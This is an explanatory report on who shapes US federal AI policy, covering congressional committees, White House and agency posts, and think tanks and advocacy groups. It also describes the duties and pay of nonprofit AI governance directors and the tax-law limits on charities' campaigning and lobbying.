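# AI governance directors and policy advocacy in Washington, D.C.

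## Who makes federal AI policy, and who tries to influence it?

AI governance means the laws, rules, standards and institutions that direct how people build and use artificial intelligence. In the United States, Congress and the executive branch make federal AI policy. Congress writes statutes and controls spending. The executive branch (the president, the White House staff, and the departments and agencies) carries out those statutes and can do a good deal under existing law without new legislation.

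Many other people in Washington, D.C. have no official power over AI, but their job is to persuade those who do. Some work for think tanks, which produce policy research and advice, or for advocacy groups, which campaign for particular policies. Others work for trade associations or AI companies. A nonprofit's director of AI governance is one of these people. Someone with the title "policy director" or "director of government affairs" (relations with lawmakers and officials) may do much the same job.

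By early December 2026, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law, so the biggest questions remain open: whether companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) must submit to outside testing, who would do the testing, and whether the testers could block a release.

### How Congress acts on AI

Congress has 535 voting members, and each runs a personal office with a small staff. The aide who covers AI usually covers several other subjects. Any member can introduce a bill with little effort, but most bills die without a vote. By mid-September 2026, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

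What gives a member real weight on AI is a seat on the right committee, because a new bill goes first to whichever committee has charge of its subject. Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, picks out four that matter for technology:

- The Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee could take up AI accountability, privacy and children's safety online.
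- The Senate Judiciary Committee deals with surveillance, and with the places where AI meets competition and civil rights.
- The House Energy and Commerce Committee handles privacy law.
- The House Oversight and Government Reform Committee can investigate how agencies buy and use AI.

The House Science Committee also has a role in AI policy because it oversees the government's standards agency. So do the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers, which write the bills that carry many smaller AI provisions.

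Outsiders care about two kinds of public committee meetings, hearings and markups. At a hearing, members question witnesses, who may include a nonprofit director. The hearing doesn't change any law, but the testimony goes on the record. At a markup, the committee goes through a bill, votes on amendments and then votes on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. The chair, who comes from the majority party, decides which bills get a markup and which subjects get a hearing. A bill that the chair dislikes can go without either until it expires at the end of the two-year Congress.

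Colorado's 8th District is a small example of why committee membership matters. Gabe Evans, a Republican on Energy and Commerce, lost the seat in November to Manny Rutinel, a main author of Colorado's AI law. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, told Bracy it would be no surprise if Rutinel joined the same committee. If he does, advocates of AI regulation will gain a committee member with experience writing it.

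AI provisions reach the president's desk in three main ways. The first is a standalone bill, which covers its own subject and has to pass on its own. The best-known current example is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier AI from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Such a bill needs a committee's approval, a majority in the House and, in practice, 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, since it takes that many to end debate on most legislation. Both chambers must then agree on identical text. Standalone AI bills do sometimes become law, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent.

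The second vehicle is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly bill that sets defence policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so members try to attach unrelated proposals to it. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which set up coordination of federal AI research, became law in January 2021 as one division of a defence bill well over a thousand pages long.

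Appropriations bills, the third vehicle, fund agencies. They can set how much an agency spends on AI and prohibit spending on a given purpose. For a small office, these provisions may matter more than any statute about its mission.

### The government posts

The people closest to the president have little legal authority but often a great deal of influence. A chief of staff cannot give orders to an AI company, but controls which questions reach the president and which agency answers them. Susie Wiles did this for AI for about eight months, and The Information, in *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, called Wiles the "undisputed AI wrangler" of the White House. On 6 November 2026, three days after the midterm elections, the White House (2026) announced that Stephen Miller would take over as chief of staff. Any outside group that had spent the year getting to know Wiles's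 staff then had to build new relationships.

A month earlier, Trump had set up a second centre for coordinating federal work on AI, the four-member Super Intelligence Force, headed by Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, as Gulf News reported in *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026). The announcement came days after Trump met the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The name follows from an executive order that told the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so official documents from late 2026 use the new term. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) adds that the Force is also meant to deal with industry and public groups,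 which makes it an obvious place for a nonprofit director to ask for a meeting. Its coordinating role does not let it regulate, so a binding rule still has to come from the president or from an agency with statutory authority.

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) has a firmer legal basis, since Congress created it in 1976 and the Senate confirms its director. The director, Michael Kratsios, advises the president and coordinates science and technology policy across agencies. OSTP helped write the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, but it cannot license a model or fine a company.

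The Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates cybersecurity policy across the government. Isenstadt and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump's cyber chief is leaving before Democrats take over the Senate* that its head, Sean Cairncross, took part in key AI decisions during 2026 and is now leaving. The post needs Senate confirmation, and Cairncross timed his departure to give Trump a chance to get a successor confirmed while Republicans still control the Senate. Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, left in June and joined OpenAI in October.

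Actual legal force comes from the Commerce Department under Secretary Howard Lutnick, which administers export controls, the rules on which goods and technologies may go abroad and to whom. In 2026, without any new AI law, those controls "effectively scrubbed" Anthropic's models from the internet, in the words of Isenstadt and Curi. Cairncross then spent part of the summer in technical meetings with the company's leaders.

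The same department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models but has no comparable power. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and by October 2026 the administration had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, compares it with the federal road-safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards that manufacturers must meet. CAISI relies on companies to share details of their models voluntarily. It is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

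Nobody has held the top job at CAISI for long. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre also stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

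The White House has become more involved in running CAISI. In April Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage it jointly with Commerce, and in October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to the pair, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Critics fear that political staff could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy nonprofit, told the Associated Press that the hope is for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make such policy. Others think that such a small centre needs the president's attention to get more money. It is too early to tell who is right, because accounts of the new arrangement rest largely on unnamed officials and one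 of the two intended supervisors is already leaving.

The least visible AI policy posts are inside the agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises how the executive branch spends and manages, first told agencies to appoint chief AI officers under Biden. Trump's OMB kept that requirement in an April 2025 memorandum, which also requires the larger agencies to run an AI governance board chaired by the deputy secretary or an equivalent official. The officers and boards decide how the government itself uses AI. If a system's output is a principal basis for a decision that seriously affects someone's rights or safety, the agency must test the system before use, assess its impact and keep monitoring it. The chief AI officer can waive one of these safeguards in writing for a particular system. These rules do not bind private companies, but a company that wants federal customers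 has to sell something agencies can use under them.

A nonprofit director cannot introduce a bill, call a hearing, issue a subpoena, impose an export control or waive a safeguard, and officials do not have to return the director's calls. The director can only try to persuade them, but may stay in the job longer than they do. Someone who took up a nonprofit post in March 2026 has already seen three people in charge of CAISI, two White House chiefs of staff and the creation of a new coordinating body, and can tell a new official what the previous one was working on.

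### The outside organisations

How outsiders try to influence policy often depends on who employs them. Think tanks such as the Cato Institute and the Center for a New American Security provide expertise by writing papers, briefing officials and testifying. Advocacy groups such as Public Citizen campaign publicly for particular results. Many nonprofits, including the Center for Democracy & Technology, both publish research and argue for specific laws. US tax law limits how much lobbying a charity may do, and how it treats an organisation depends more on these activities than on what the organisation calls itself.

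Trade associations such as NetChoice, whose members include large internet companies, represent the companies that pay their dues. They usually take positions that their members can all accept, so a company with stronger views will send its own policy team. These company teams have the most money. According to Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power* (2026), AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet among the big spenders, and OpenAI and Anthropic each set a company record in the first quarter of 2026.

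Funders influence policy less directly. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, can shape the field by choosing which organisations to fund, without sending anyone to Capitol Hill.

The groups can also be sorted by what they worry about. This divides them differently from the categories above, and is probably more useful for following an argument in Washington.

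Some groups fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. The Center for AI Safety, which has a lobbying arm in Washington, argued in a one-sentence statement in 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The Future of Life Institute went further in 2025 and called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Groups with this outlook tend to push Congress to require testing of frontier models.

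Civil rights, consumer and labour organisations focus on harms to people now, such as biased hiring tools, surveillance, and jobs lost or made worse. Janet Haven, executive director of the research institute Data & Society, wants Congress to advance "a public interest, people-first vision for AI in society" (Haven, *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures*, 2026). The Center for Democracy & Technology describes its cause as "civil rights and civil liberties in the digital age". The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, named its 2025 AI campaign "Workers First".

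The national-security think tanks mostly ask how the United States can stay ahead of China and keep dangerous capabilities out of hostile hands. In 2025, the Center for a New American Security published a report titled *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. The Special Competitive Studies Project, which the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded, says its mission is to "strengthen America's long-term competitiveness". These groups may favour strict controls on exports but very few on developers at home, so they are hard to place on a scale from more regulation to less.

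Groups that favour light regulation think a bad law is the larger danger. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls for "light-touch regulation that addresses core concerns without sacrificing AI innovation" in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. NetChoice says it aims to "make the internet safe for free enterprise and free expression".

The camps are looser than this description suggests. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in how the government tests its models, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both on the left of the Democratic coalition, want to curb superintelligence and halt new data centres. The first demand would suit the Future of Life Institute, while the second comes from a separate dispute over the local effects of data centres and the power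 of the companies behind them.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. By the next morning, the Associated Press had counted at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changing hands (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Republicans hold the committee chairs until the new Congress meets in January 2027.

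The first and most certain change will be in the committee chairs. From January, Democrats will set hearing agendas, decide on markups and have subpoena power, none of which requires the president's signature. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, who is in line to lead House Energy and Commerce, promises a "bold agenda" to "rein in Big Tech". Several large Washington law firms have already begun hiring lawyers for clients who expect a summons. A Democratic Senate can also refuse to confirm Trump's nominees, including Cairncross's successor if the White House is slow to nominate one.

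Passing a law is harder, but Hashim (2026) is optimistic in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. Election-night projections gave Democrats up to 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. With 56 senators, they would need only four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Hashim expects a bill tougher than the FRONTIER Act in the first months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval for the most powerful models and a narrower preemption clause (the part that overrides state laws). Hashim also thinks members of Congress will be less afraid of the industry's super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections.

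That forecast depends on Democrats agreeing with one another, and they may not. Representative Scott Peters, a moderate from California, has called the AI debate so far "pretty populist, pretty devoid of fact", a view quite different from Sanders's. Haven worries instead that members of both parties have long tended to give in to the technology industry's money and its warnings about growth and national security, and that the companies are already courting the winners.

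Londono concludes that only a modest bill could avoid a presidential veto, because the administration wants light regulation. Hashim thinks Trump might sign something stronger, because the defeat could discredit the advisers who steered the party into it and because AI companies thinking ahead to 2028 will soften their opposition. The change of chief of staff three days after the vote is consistent with Hashim's first reason, but it doesn't show that Miller wants frontier AI regulation, and Londono's prediction depends on fewer assumptions.

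Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member votes and Hashim's projections hold, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. That is a lot, but Congress has overridden Trump before on a bill with AI provisions. He vetoed the defence bill that carried the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, for reasons unrelated to AI, and a Republican Senate voted 81 to 13 to override him. The first defence bill that the new Democratic majorities will write from the start is the one for fiscal year 2028, which on the usual timetable would reach the president in December 2027.

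## What does a director of US AI governance at a nonprofit do?

A director of US AI governance decides which changes to federal AI policy a nonprofit will pursue and leads that work. The job can include overseeing research, meeting congressional staff, drafting bill text, managing a team and raising money, though few directors spend equal time on all of these.

The exact title is rare. The Future Society's *Senior Associate, AI Governance*, an advert for a more junior post at the international nonprofit, mentions an "incoming Director of U.S. AI Governance". More common titles can cover quite different jobs. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has recruited several "Directors of Policy" at once, each in charge of one subject, such as national security or the workforce. A separate director of government affairs deals with lawmakers.

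Most of the evidence about these jobs comes from adverts, which show what an employer hopes someone will do. A few people, mostly from groups worried about catastrophic risk, have described the work from experience, and their accounts are messier than the adverts.

### Research, lobbying and running a programme

In summer 2026, GovAI, a think tank with offices in London and Washington, was hiring a *Head of US Policy*. The head sets the agenda for six researchers on US policy, a team that GovAI hopes to expand, perhaps to dozens. The head also helps them choose questions, checks the quality of their work and mentors them. The team publishes reports and writes private analysis for officials and others who request it. GovAI wants its staff to act as "honest brokers" and not to start from "predetermined conclusions", so a congressional office drafting a bill that the researchers think unwise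 should presumably still get useful help from them.

Encode's *Director of Federal Affairs* describes a lobbying job at an advocacy group active in Washington and the states. The director works to get Encode's proposals into law and leads its defence against federal preemption of state AI laws. The AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that wants the country to prepare for superintelligence, divides this kind of work. In its *Director of Government Affairs* (2026), the director mainly covers the House, and a president of government affairs coordinates the wider plan.

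The Federation of American Scientists' *Director, AI Policy* describes a job running a whole programme, which covers frontier AI safety, civil rights, the government's own use of AI, and AI for science and energy. The director is responsible for a multi-million-dollar budget, manages specialists in several of these fields and raises money for the programme. The Federation wants someone who takes catastrophic risk seriously without treating fairness or public benefit "as afterthoughts", so the director has to work with groups that often disagree with each other.

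The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank focused on advanced AI and national security, combines research and outreach in one post. IAPS's *Policy Director* describes a director who personally builds relations with Congress and federal agencies and also advises researchers on which of their questions matter for policy, how to frame the findings and whom to take them to. IAPS calls this a "player–coach" role. The role does not fully combine GovAI's job with Encode's, because the researchers at IAPS have their own leadership and the director's listed duties do not include negotiating bill text.

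Groups with very different politics can hire for nearly the same work. In 2026, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally favours light regulation, advertised for an *Associate Director*, one rank below director, to do both research and outreach. The associate director leads the AI research agenda, writes reports and opinion articles, meets members of Congress and agency staff, and helps with fundraising. Most of this resembles the work at IAPS, though the conclusions may differ.

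ControlAI, which wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, runs its Washington office more like an election campaign. Its US director, Connor Leahy, leads a team whose policy advisers contact many congressional offices. ControlAI refuses to support policies that don't address the risk of extinction, including moratoriums on data centres, so Leahy has far fewer positions to work out than the Federation's director. ControlAI's *Policy Advisor* reports that the group briefed more than 300 congressional offices in just over a year, and discourages applicants who mainly want to do research. An earlier advert, ControlAI's *(Senior) Policy Advisor* (2026), gave priority to Republicans and the national-security community.

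CivAI's director of policy arranges live software demonstrations that show officials what AI can do, according to the job posting *Director of Policy (Washington, DC or Berkeley, CA)*. CivAI makes no specific policy proposals. It says this is because it is a 501(c)(3), or US charity, although the law lets charities recommend policies and do some lobbying.

### Reporting lines, experience and pay

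Someone who heads all of an organisation's policy work usually reports to its executive director. A director who handles only government affairs may have one or two vice presidents between them and the executive director, as in the 2025 post described in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Director of Government Affairs*.

| Organisation and post | Reports to | Experience asked for | Advertised salary |
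|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, Head of US Policy | Executive director | No fixed minimum | $170,000–205,000 |
| IAPS, Policy Director | Executive director | Record of work with policymakers; no set number of years | $141,000–180,000 |
| Encode, Director of Federal Affairs | Not stated | 3–10+ years | $175,000–210,000 |
| AI Policy Network, Director of Government Affairs | President of government affairs | 5+ years | $140,000–180,000 |
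| Federation of American Scientists, Director, AI Policy | Not stated | 10+ years | $175,000–215,000 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, Director of Government Affairs (2025) | Vice president of government affairs | 7+ years, with 2+ in Congress or the executive branch | $175,000–250,000 |
| CivAI, Director of Policy | Not stated | 2+ years | $130,000–200,000 |
| ITIF, Associate Director | President | 5+ years | $110,000–155,000 |
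| ControlAI, Policy Advisor | US director | Early career or experienced | $90,000–160,000 |

Most director-level posts offered in 2026 pay between about $140,000 and $215,000. Pay depends only partly on rank. The Future of Life Institute's *US Policy Team Member* (2026) listed a salary of $85,000 to $195,000 for staff who report to the institute's head of US policy, so an experienced team member there could earn more than a director at the AI Policy Network.

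Government experience seems to raise pay the most. Encode will go above its salary range for people who have held senior congressional posts, such as chief of staff to a member or staff director of a committee. These people already know the aides a lobbyist needs to reach, and they have seen how bills stall.

Employers often don't expect candidates to know much about AI. Encode prefers such knowledge but doesn't require it, and ControlAI says it can teach its advisers what they need. Research-heavy posts have stricter requirements. GovAI asks for good judgment about which questions are worth studying, and the Federation expects fluency in subjects such as testing models for dangerous capabilities.

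### Choosing what to work on

IAPS asks its director to set priorities for the next six to twelve months, which means weighing decisions officials are about to make against problems that may arise later. With a small team, this mostly means turning work down. At Encode, the director also has to decide whether to pursue each proposal through the NDAA, an appropriations bill or a standalone bill.

A plan like this goes out of date when influence over AI policy shifts. In March 2026 the White House published an AI policy framework that lawmakers would have to enact or block. Lobbyists who had focused on the White House for more than a year then turned to Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026). The November elections will have forced any director whose plan depended on Republican committee chairs to revise it again.

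Some aims take far longer than a planning period. In *How Policy Changes are Effectively Implemented within the US Government*, Carson, who founded the nonprofit SeedAI, describes spending three years on one provision for the defence bill. Carson wanted the Pentagon to study what could go wrong when several language models interact in systems that support military decisions. The first version gave the task to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, which resented outsiders telling it what to study. A later version named a different Pentagon office and passed. Carson then discovered that DARPA had started its own programme, and credits the three years of pressure. The timing fits, but DARPA may have had other reasons.

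The officials a director advises work to much shorter deadlines. A former adviser in the White House science office told Statecraft, an interview publication, that the White House chief of staff can look about ten days ahead and that people there need advice immediately. A director who starts writing only when officials ask a question will probably answer too late.

The director also has to decide how much to compromise. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists this as a duty, asking its director to weigh "ideal policy objectives" against what is politically feasible. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, suggests deciding in advance which parts of a policy are essential. For example, someone who wants a price on carbon, and thinks either a tax or a trading scheme would work, can let lawmakers choose. García Martínez briefs British parliamentarians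 for ControlAI, which has refused to compromise on its main message. Early on, staff and MPs warned that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word, and more than 100 parliamentarians have since supported the statement, though signing a statement is easier for a politician than voting for a ban.

### Meeting congressional staff

Encode says its director should know members and staff of the Commerce, Armed Services, Judiciary and Appropriations committees. The AI Policy Network adds the House Science and Foreign Affairs committees. Directors deal mostly with aides, because aides read the drafts and advise the members.

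Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group that asked Congress for mandatory safety rules. In a May 2025 appeal for donations, he wrote that the group held half-hour meetings about once a quarter with most of the people who handle AI in the House and Senate. He said it had two lobbyists for 535 members and about 250 committees and subcommittees, and had held 406 congressional meetings in just under two years. That averages about fifty meetings a quarter. The pace probably rose as the team grew, but at anything near that rate the group could meet regularly with only a fraction of Congress, so a director needs a short list of offices to focus on.

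*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by the pseudonymous writers Orpheus and hath, is the most detailed account of what happens in meetings with congressional staff. It discusses 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus held in May and June 2023 while working at the Center for AI Safety. Orpheus emailed technology aides without an introduction, and many replied. Orpheus began each meeting by offering to answer questions. Usually the aide wanted Orpheus to start, so Orpheus briefly described the security risks from advanced AI and some ideas for regulating it, then paused. Aides asked about extinction, deepfakes, or how to regulate without losing to China.

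About one office in ten was considering introducing AI legislation or taking a central part in someone else's. Orpheus found about four aides who cared a lot about extinction risk and could help advance a bill. Orpheus believes that finding them was most of the trip's value, but admits that the meetings are hard to judge because aides are polite to everyone. Congress knew much less about AI in 2023, so a newcomer today might get fewer replies.

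Lawmakers tend to object when a visitor brings only a warning. One British parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez now brings up possible next steps much earlier in the conversation. American aides often asked Green-Lowe what other groups thought of a proposal, since few offices want to back a bill that has no chance of passing. A director has to keep talking to companies, unions and rival nonprofits, partly to be able to answer that question.

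Some meetings involve no request. Varun Krovi, then head of government relations at the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, explained in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* that aides relax when a visitor isn't asking them to support a particular bill, and that the trust lasts. Green-Lowe's group held panels on subjects such as AI and music, mainly to meet aides who would otherwise never have heard of the group.

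These contacts become useful when an aide is in a hurry. In *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow*, Nickelson recalls working for a senator on the Commerce Committee, which held a hearing or markup almost every week. The office spent two to five days preparing the senator's briefing for each one, and met interest groups during that time. A group the aide already knows may have a better chance of getting its view into the briefing than one still waiting for a reply.

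### Writing for officials

Aides frequently asked Orpheus for draft legislation, and Orpheus regretted not having any. Directors who lobby write a lot of it. Encode's director drafts and negotiates bills, amendments and report language, which is the text a committee publishes with a bill to explain what it expects from an agency. The AI Policy Network also wants questions for members to ask at hearings, and "questions for the record", which witnesses answer in writing afterwards. A member can use a good question the same week, without waiting for a bill to pass.

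The AI Policy Institute, another Washington nonprofit, also draws on opinion polls. Its *Director of Policy* describes a director who turns research into legislative proposals that take public opinion into account.

Green-Lowe's group wrote a complete model bill. In 2025 several congressional offices invited the group to suggest AI safety measures for the defence and appropriations bills, and it sent fifteen. Green-Lowe also reports that three offices accepted the group's edits to their own draft bills, none of which became law. This claim comes from an appeal to donors, and outsiders cannot check it because Washington etiquette prevented Green-Lowe from naming the offices. However, an advocate trying to impress donors had little reason to mention that the bills had failed.

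An agency considering a new policy may also publish a request for comment or for information, and anyone can reply in writing. Encode and ITIF both list replying to these requests among their duties. In 2023 Orpheus helped write a response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, on holding AI developers accountable. The response was more than 20 pages long, and Orpheus later wished it had been much shorter. Halfway through the meetings, Orpheus began carrying a printed one-page summary instead.

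A director can also help officials without drafting policy language for them. ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* describes how the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a national-security think tank, worked with the Biden administration on proposed limits on American investment abroad. Toner, then its interim head, says her staff asked officials how they would carry out the limits and whether they had the information to do it. Officials can act on such questions without adopting the think tank's view of whether the limits are wise.

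### Managing the organisation

IAPS organises its outreach on what it calls a "hub-and-spoke" model. The director and a small policy and communications team form the hub. The spokes are research liaisons, who belong to the research side but also lead briefings and write quick responses in their own fields. If an aide asks about chip smuggling, the director can pass the question to the liaison who studies it. The liaison gives the briefing, and the director makes sure it meets the organisation's standards and fits its other plans.

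When researchers give the briefings, aides can question an expert and the director doesn't have to master every subject. But each briefing takes time away from research. IAPS is evidently worried about this, since it asks the director more than once to protect researchers' time for "deep work". Some excellent researchers also explain things badly to people in a hurry. ControlAI avoids both problems by hiring people only for outreach, but its advisers have to learn the technical material well enough to answer questions.

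At IAPS, the director gives final approval to important publications and sensitive public positions. A careless sentence in a press comment can commit the organisation to a bill its staff have barely read, or offend an office they spent a year winning over. The director also manages at least two people and decides when reports come out and which audience sees them first.

The amount of fundraising in the job varies widely between organizations. The Federation of American Scientists expects its AI director to build relations with philanthropic funders, while staff one level down help with budgets and draft reports to funders. ITIF's associate director develops proposals and cultivates donors. IAPS and GovAI do not list fundraising among the duties of their policy heads. GovAI also relieves its policy head of other work. Its *DC Chief of Staff* describes a colleague who handles hiring, events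 and much of the incoming correspondence, and who would also manage the search for the head of US policy.

Leaders of small groups rarely have such help. Green-Lowe joined the Center for AI Policy as legislative director, kept that work after taking charge of the organisation, and also wrote every funding application until October 2024. Recruiting one employee in 2024 took about 80 hours, so filling six posts would have taken twelve full working weeks. The meetings on Capitol Hill would have stopped without this fundraising and hiring, though very little of it looks like policy work.

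On an ordinary day, ControlAI says in its job advert, an adviser might email dozens of aides in the morning, help a senior leader with a briefing over lunch, visit congressional offices in the afternoon and revise the briefing materials in the evening. Encode warns in its advert of emergency requests and weekend work.

### An example: two weeks after a draft bill appears

The following example is illustrative. The bill and the think tank are invented, but the tasks come from the duties above.

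Suppose the chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee publishes a 90-page draft bill one Monday in February 2027. The bill would require outside tests of frontier models, and the chair asks for comments within two weeks. The director works at a think tank structured like IAPS and has two direct reports and several research liaisons.

The director reads the draft that evening and picks out three sections: which models it covers, who tests them, and which state laws it would override. The think tank's current priorities include testing but not state law, so the director leaves the state-law section to other groups. The director also postpones an event on chip exports to free up a researcher.

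On Tuesday the liaison for model testing writes a summary, and the director cuts it to one page. A reporter wants a comment by noon. The communications manager drafts one that welcomes the bill. Nobody has finished checking the bill's definitions, so the director changes the draft to welcome the hearing the chair has promised instead.

From Wednesday to Friday the director and the liaison visit committee staff from both parties. The liaison does most of the talking. One aide asks what the AI companies think. The director phoned two of them on Tuesday and can relay what those two said. Another aide asks for better wording on who does the testing. Proposing it counts as lobbying, so the director starts recording the hours spent on it separately.

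The problem is that the draft lets each company choose and pay its own tester. Over the weekend, the team writes an amendment that would have CAISI, the government's testing centre, assign the tester instead. A researcher objects that CAISI is too small to handle the work, so the director adds a fallback in which CAISI approves a list of testers and each company picks from it.

The director sends both versions to committee staff on the second Monday. The chair's lawyer prefers the fallback. On Tuesday an aide to the senior Republican asks for hearing questions, and the director sends four, hoping a member will use one. On Wednesday an allied group circulates a joint letter that demands the stronger version and calls anything less a gift to industry. The director declines to sign because it would undercut the fallback, and phones the group's leader to explain before the letter comes out.

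The director spends Thursday on a funder's questions and a staff member's annual review. On Friday the think tank submits six pages of comments, and the liaisons return to their research. Nobody knows yet whether either version will make it through the markup.

Other directors would spend the same two weeks differently. Encode's director would probably start by negotiating the wording of the preemption clause. GovAI's could ask researchers to compare several ways of choosing testers and let the committee pick one. ITIF's associate director might publish an analysis of what the tests would cost developers. Leahy would want to know whether the bill does anything to stop superintelligence. If it doesn't, ControlAI's advisers would probably use their meetings to ask for a bill that does.

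## What does the law allow these organisations to do?

Tax law is why the director in the example above began recording hours when an aide asked for better wording. Think tanks are usually charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, a charity must stay out of elections and keep its lobbying small. Advocacy groups often choose section 501(c)(4) instead, which has looser rules but gives donors no charitable deduction. Many groups of both kinds must also report their lobbying under a separate disclosure law, which defines lobbying differently.

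### Elections

A 501(c)(3) may not support or oppose any candidate for public office. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022), the fullest official account of the rules, describes the ban as absolute. A charity that breaks it owes a tax of 10% of what it spent doing so and can lose its tax exemption. In practice, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may let a charity keep its exemption if the breach was small and unintentional and the charity has corrected it.

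Charities may educate voters in a nonpartisan way, but this is risky for a group that works on only one subject. The IRS may treat a voting-record guide as campaigning if it covers a narrow range of issues and the charity distributes it widely during an election. A mass mailing on how candidates voted on AI could meet both conditions. Pledges are also risky, because in 1976 the IRS ruled against a group that asked candidates to sign a code of fair campaign practices and then published who had signed and who had refused. The IRS would probably treat an AI safety pledge the same way.

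A charity can still take sides on issues that divide the candidates. To decide whether a statement counts as campaigning, the IRS considers its timing, whether it names a candidate or mentions the election, and whether the charity regularly makes similar statements. Criticising a bill in March is ordinary advocacy, but attacking its sponsor by name in late October, with a reminder to vote, is probably campaigning. The charity's director may endorse a candidate as a private citizen, without using the charity's resources.

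The ban covers only elected offices. A charity could urge senators to reject the next nominee for national cyber director, though this would count as lobbying.

The government's commitment to the ban has weakened for churches, but this does not permit AI think tanks to endorse candidates. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement*, the government joined two churches and two religious nonprofits in asking a Texas federal court to stop the IRS from enforcing the ban against the churches. The court dismissed the case in March 2026 for lack of jurisdiction. Accounting Today's *DOJ sides with churches in political speech case* (2026) reports that in September the Justice Department told an appeals court it largely agrees with the religious groups.

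### How much a charity may lobby

By default, lobbying must be "no substantial part" of a charity's activities. No statute defines "substantial". The IRS looks at all the circumstances, including volunteers' hours. A charity can lose its tax exemption over a single year of excessive lobbying. Courts haven't settled on a percentage. One held in 1955 that less than 5% of a charity's activities was not substantial, and another held in 1974 that 16 to 20% of spending was substantial. A third, in 1972, refused to use a percentage test.

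Most charities, but not churches or private foundations, can replace this test with a formula called the 501(h) expenditure test by filing a short form with the IRS. The formula applies to "exempt purpose expenditures", which include salaries, overheads and the lobbying itself but exclude fundraising costs and some capital spending. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the lobbying limit as 20% of the first $500,000 of these expenditures, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million a year. A charity may spend no more than a quarter of its limit on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators.

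Take a think tank with $3 million of qualifying spending:

- 20% of the first $500,000 is $100,000.
- 15% of the second $500,000 is $75,000.
- 10% of the third $500,000 is $50,000.
- 5% of the remaining $1.5 million is $75,000.

Its limit is therefore $300,000. It could spend all of that on direct lobbying, but no more than $75,000 of it on appeals to the public. If it spent $340,000 on direct lobbying, it would owe $10,000 in tax, which is 25% of the extra $40,000. It would lose its exemption only if its lobbying over four years came to more than 150% of its combined limits for those years, or $1.8 million if its budget stayed the same. The same test applies separately to appeals to the public.

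| Qualifying spending in a year | Lobbying limit | Limit as a share of spending | Maximum for appeals to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% | $25,000 |
| $1 million | $175,000 | 17.5% | $43,750 |
| $3 million | $300,000 | 10% | $75,000 |
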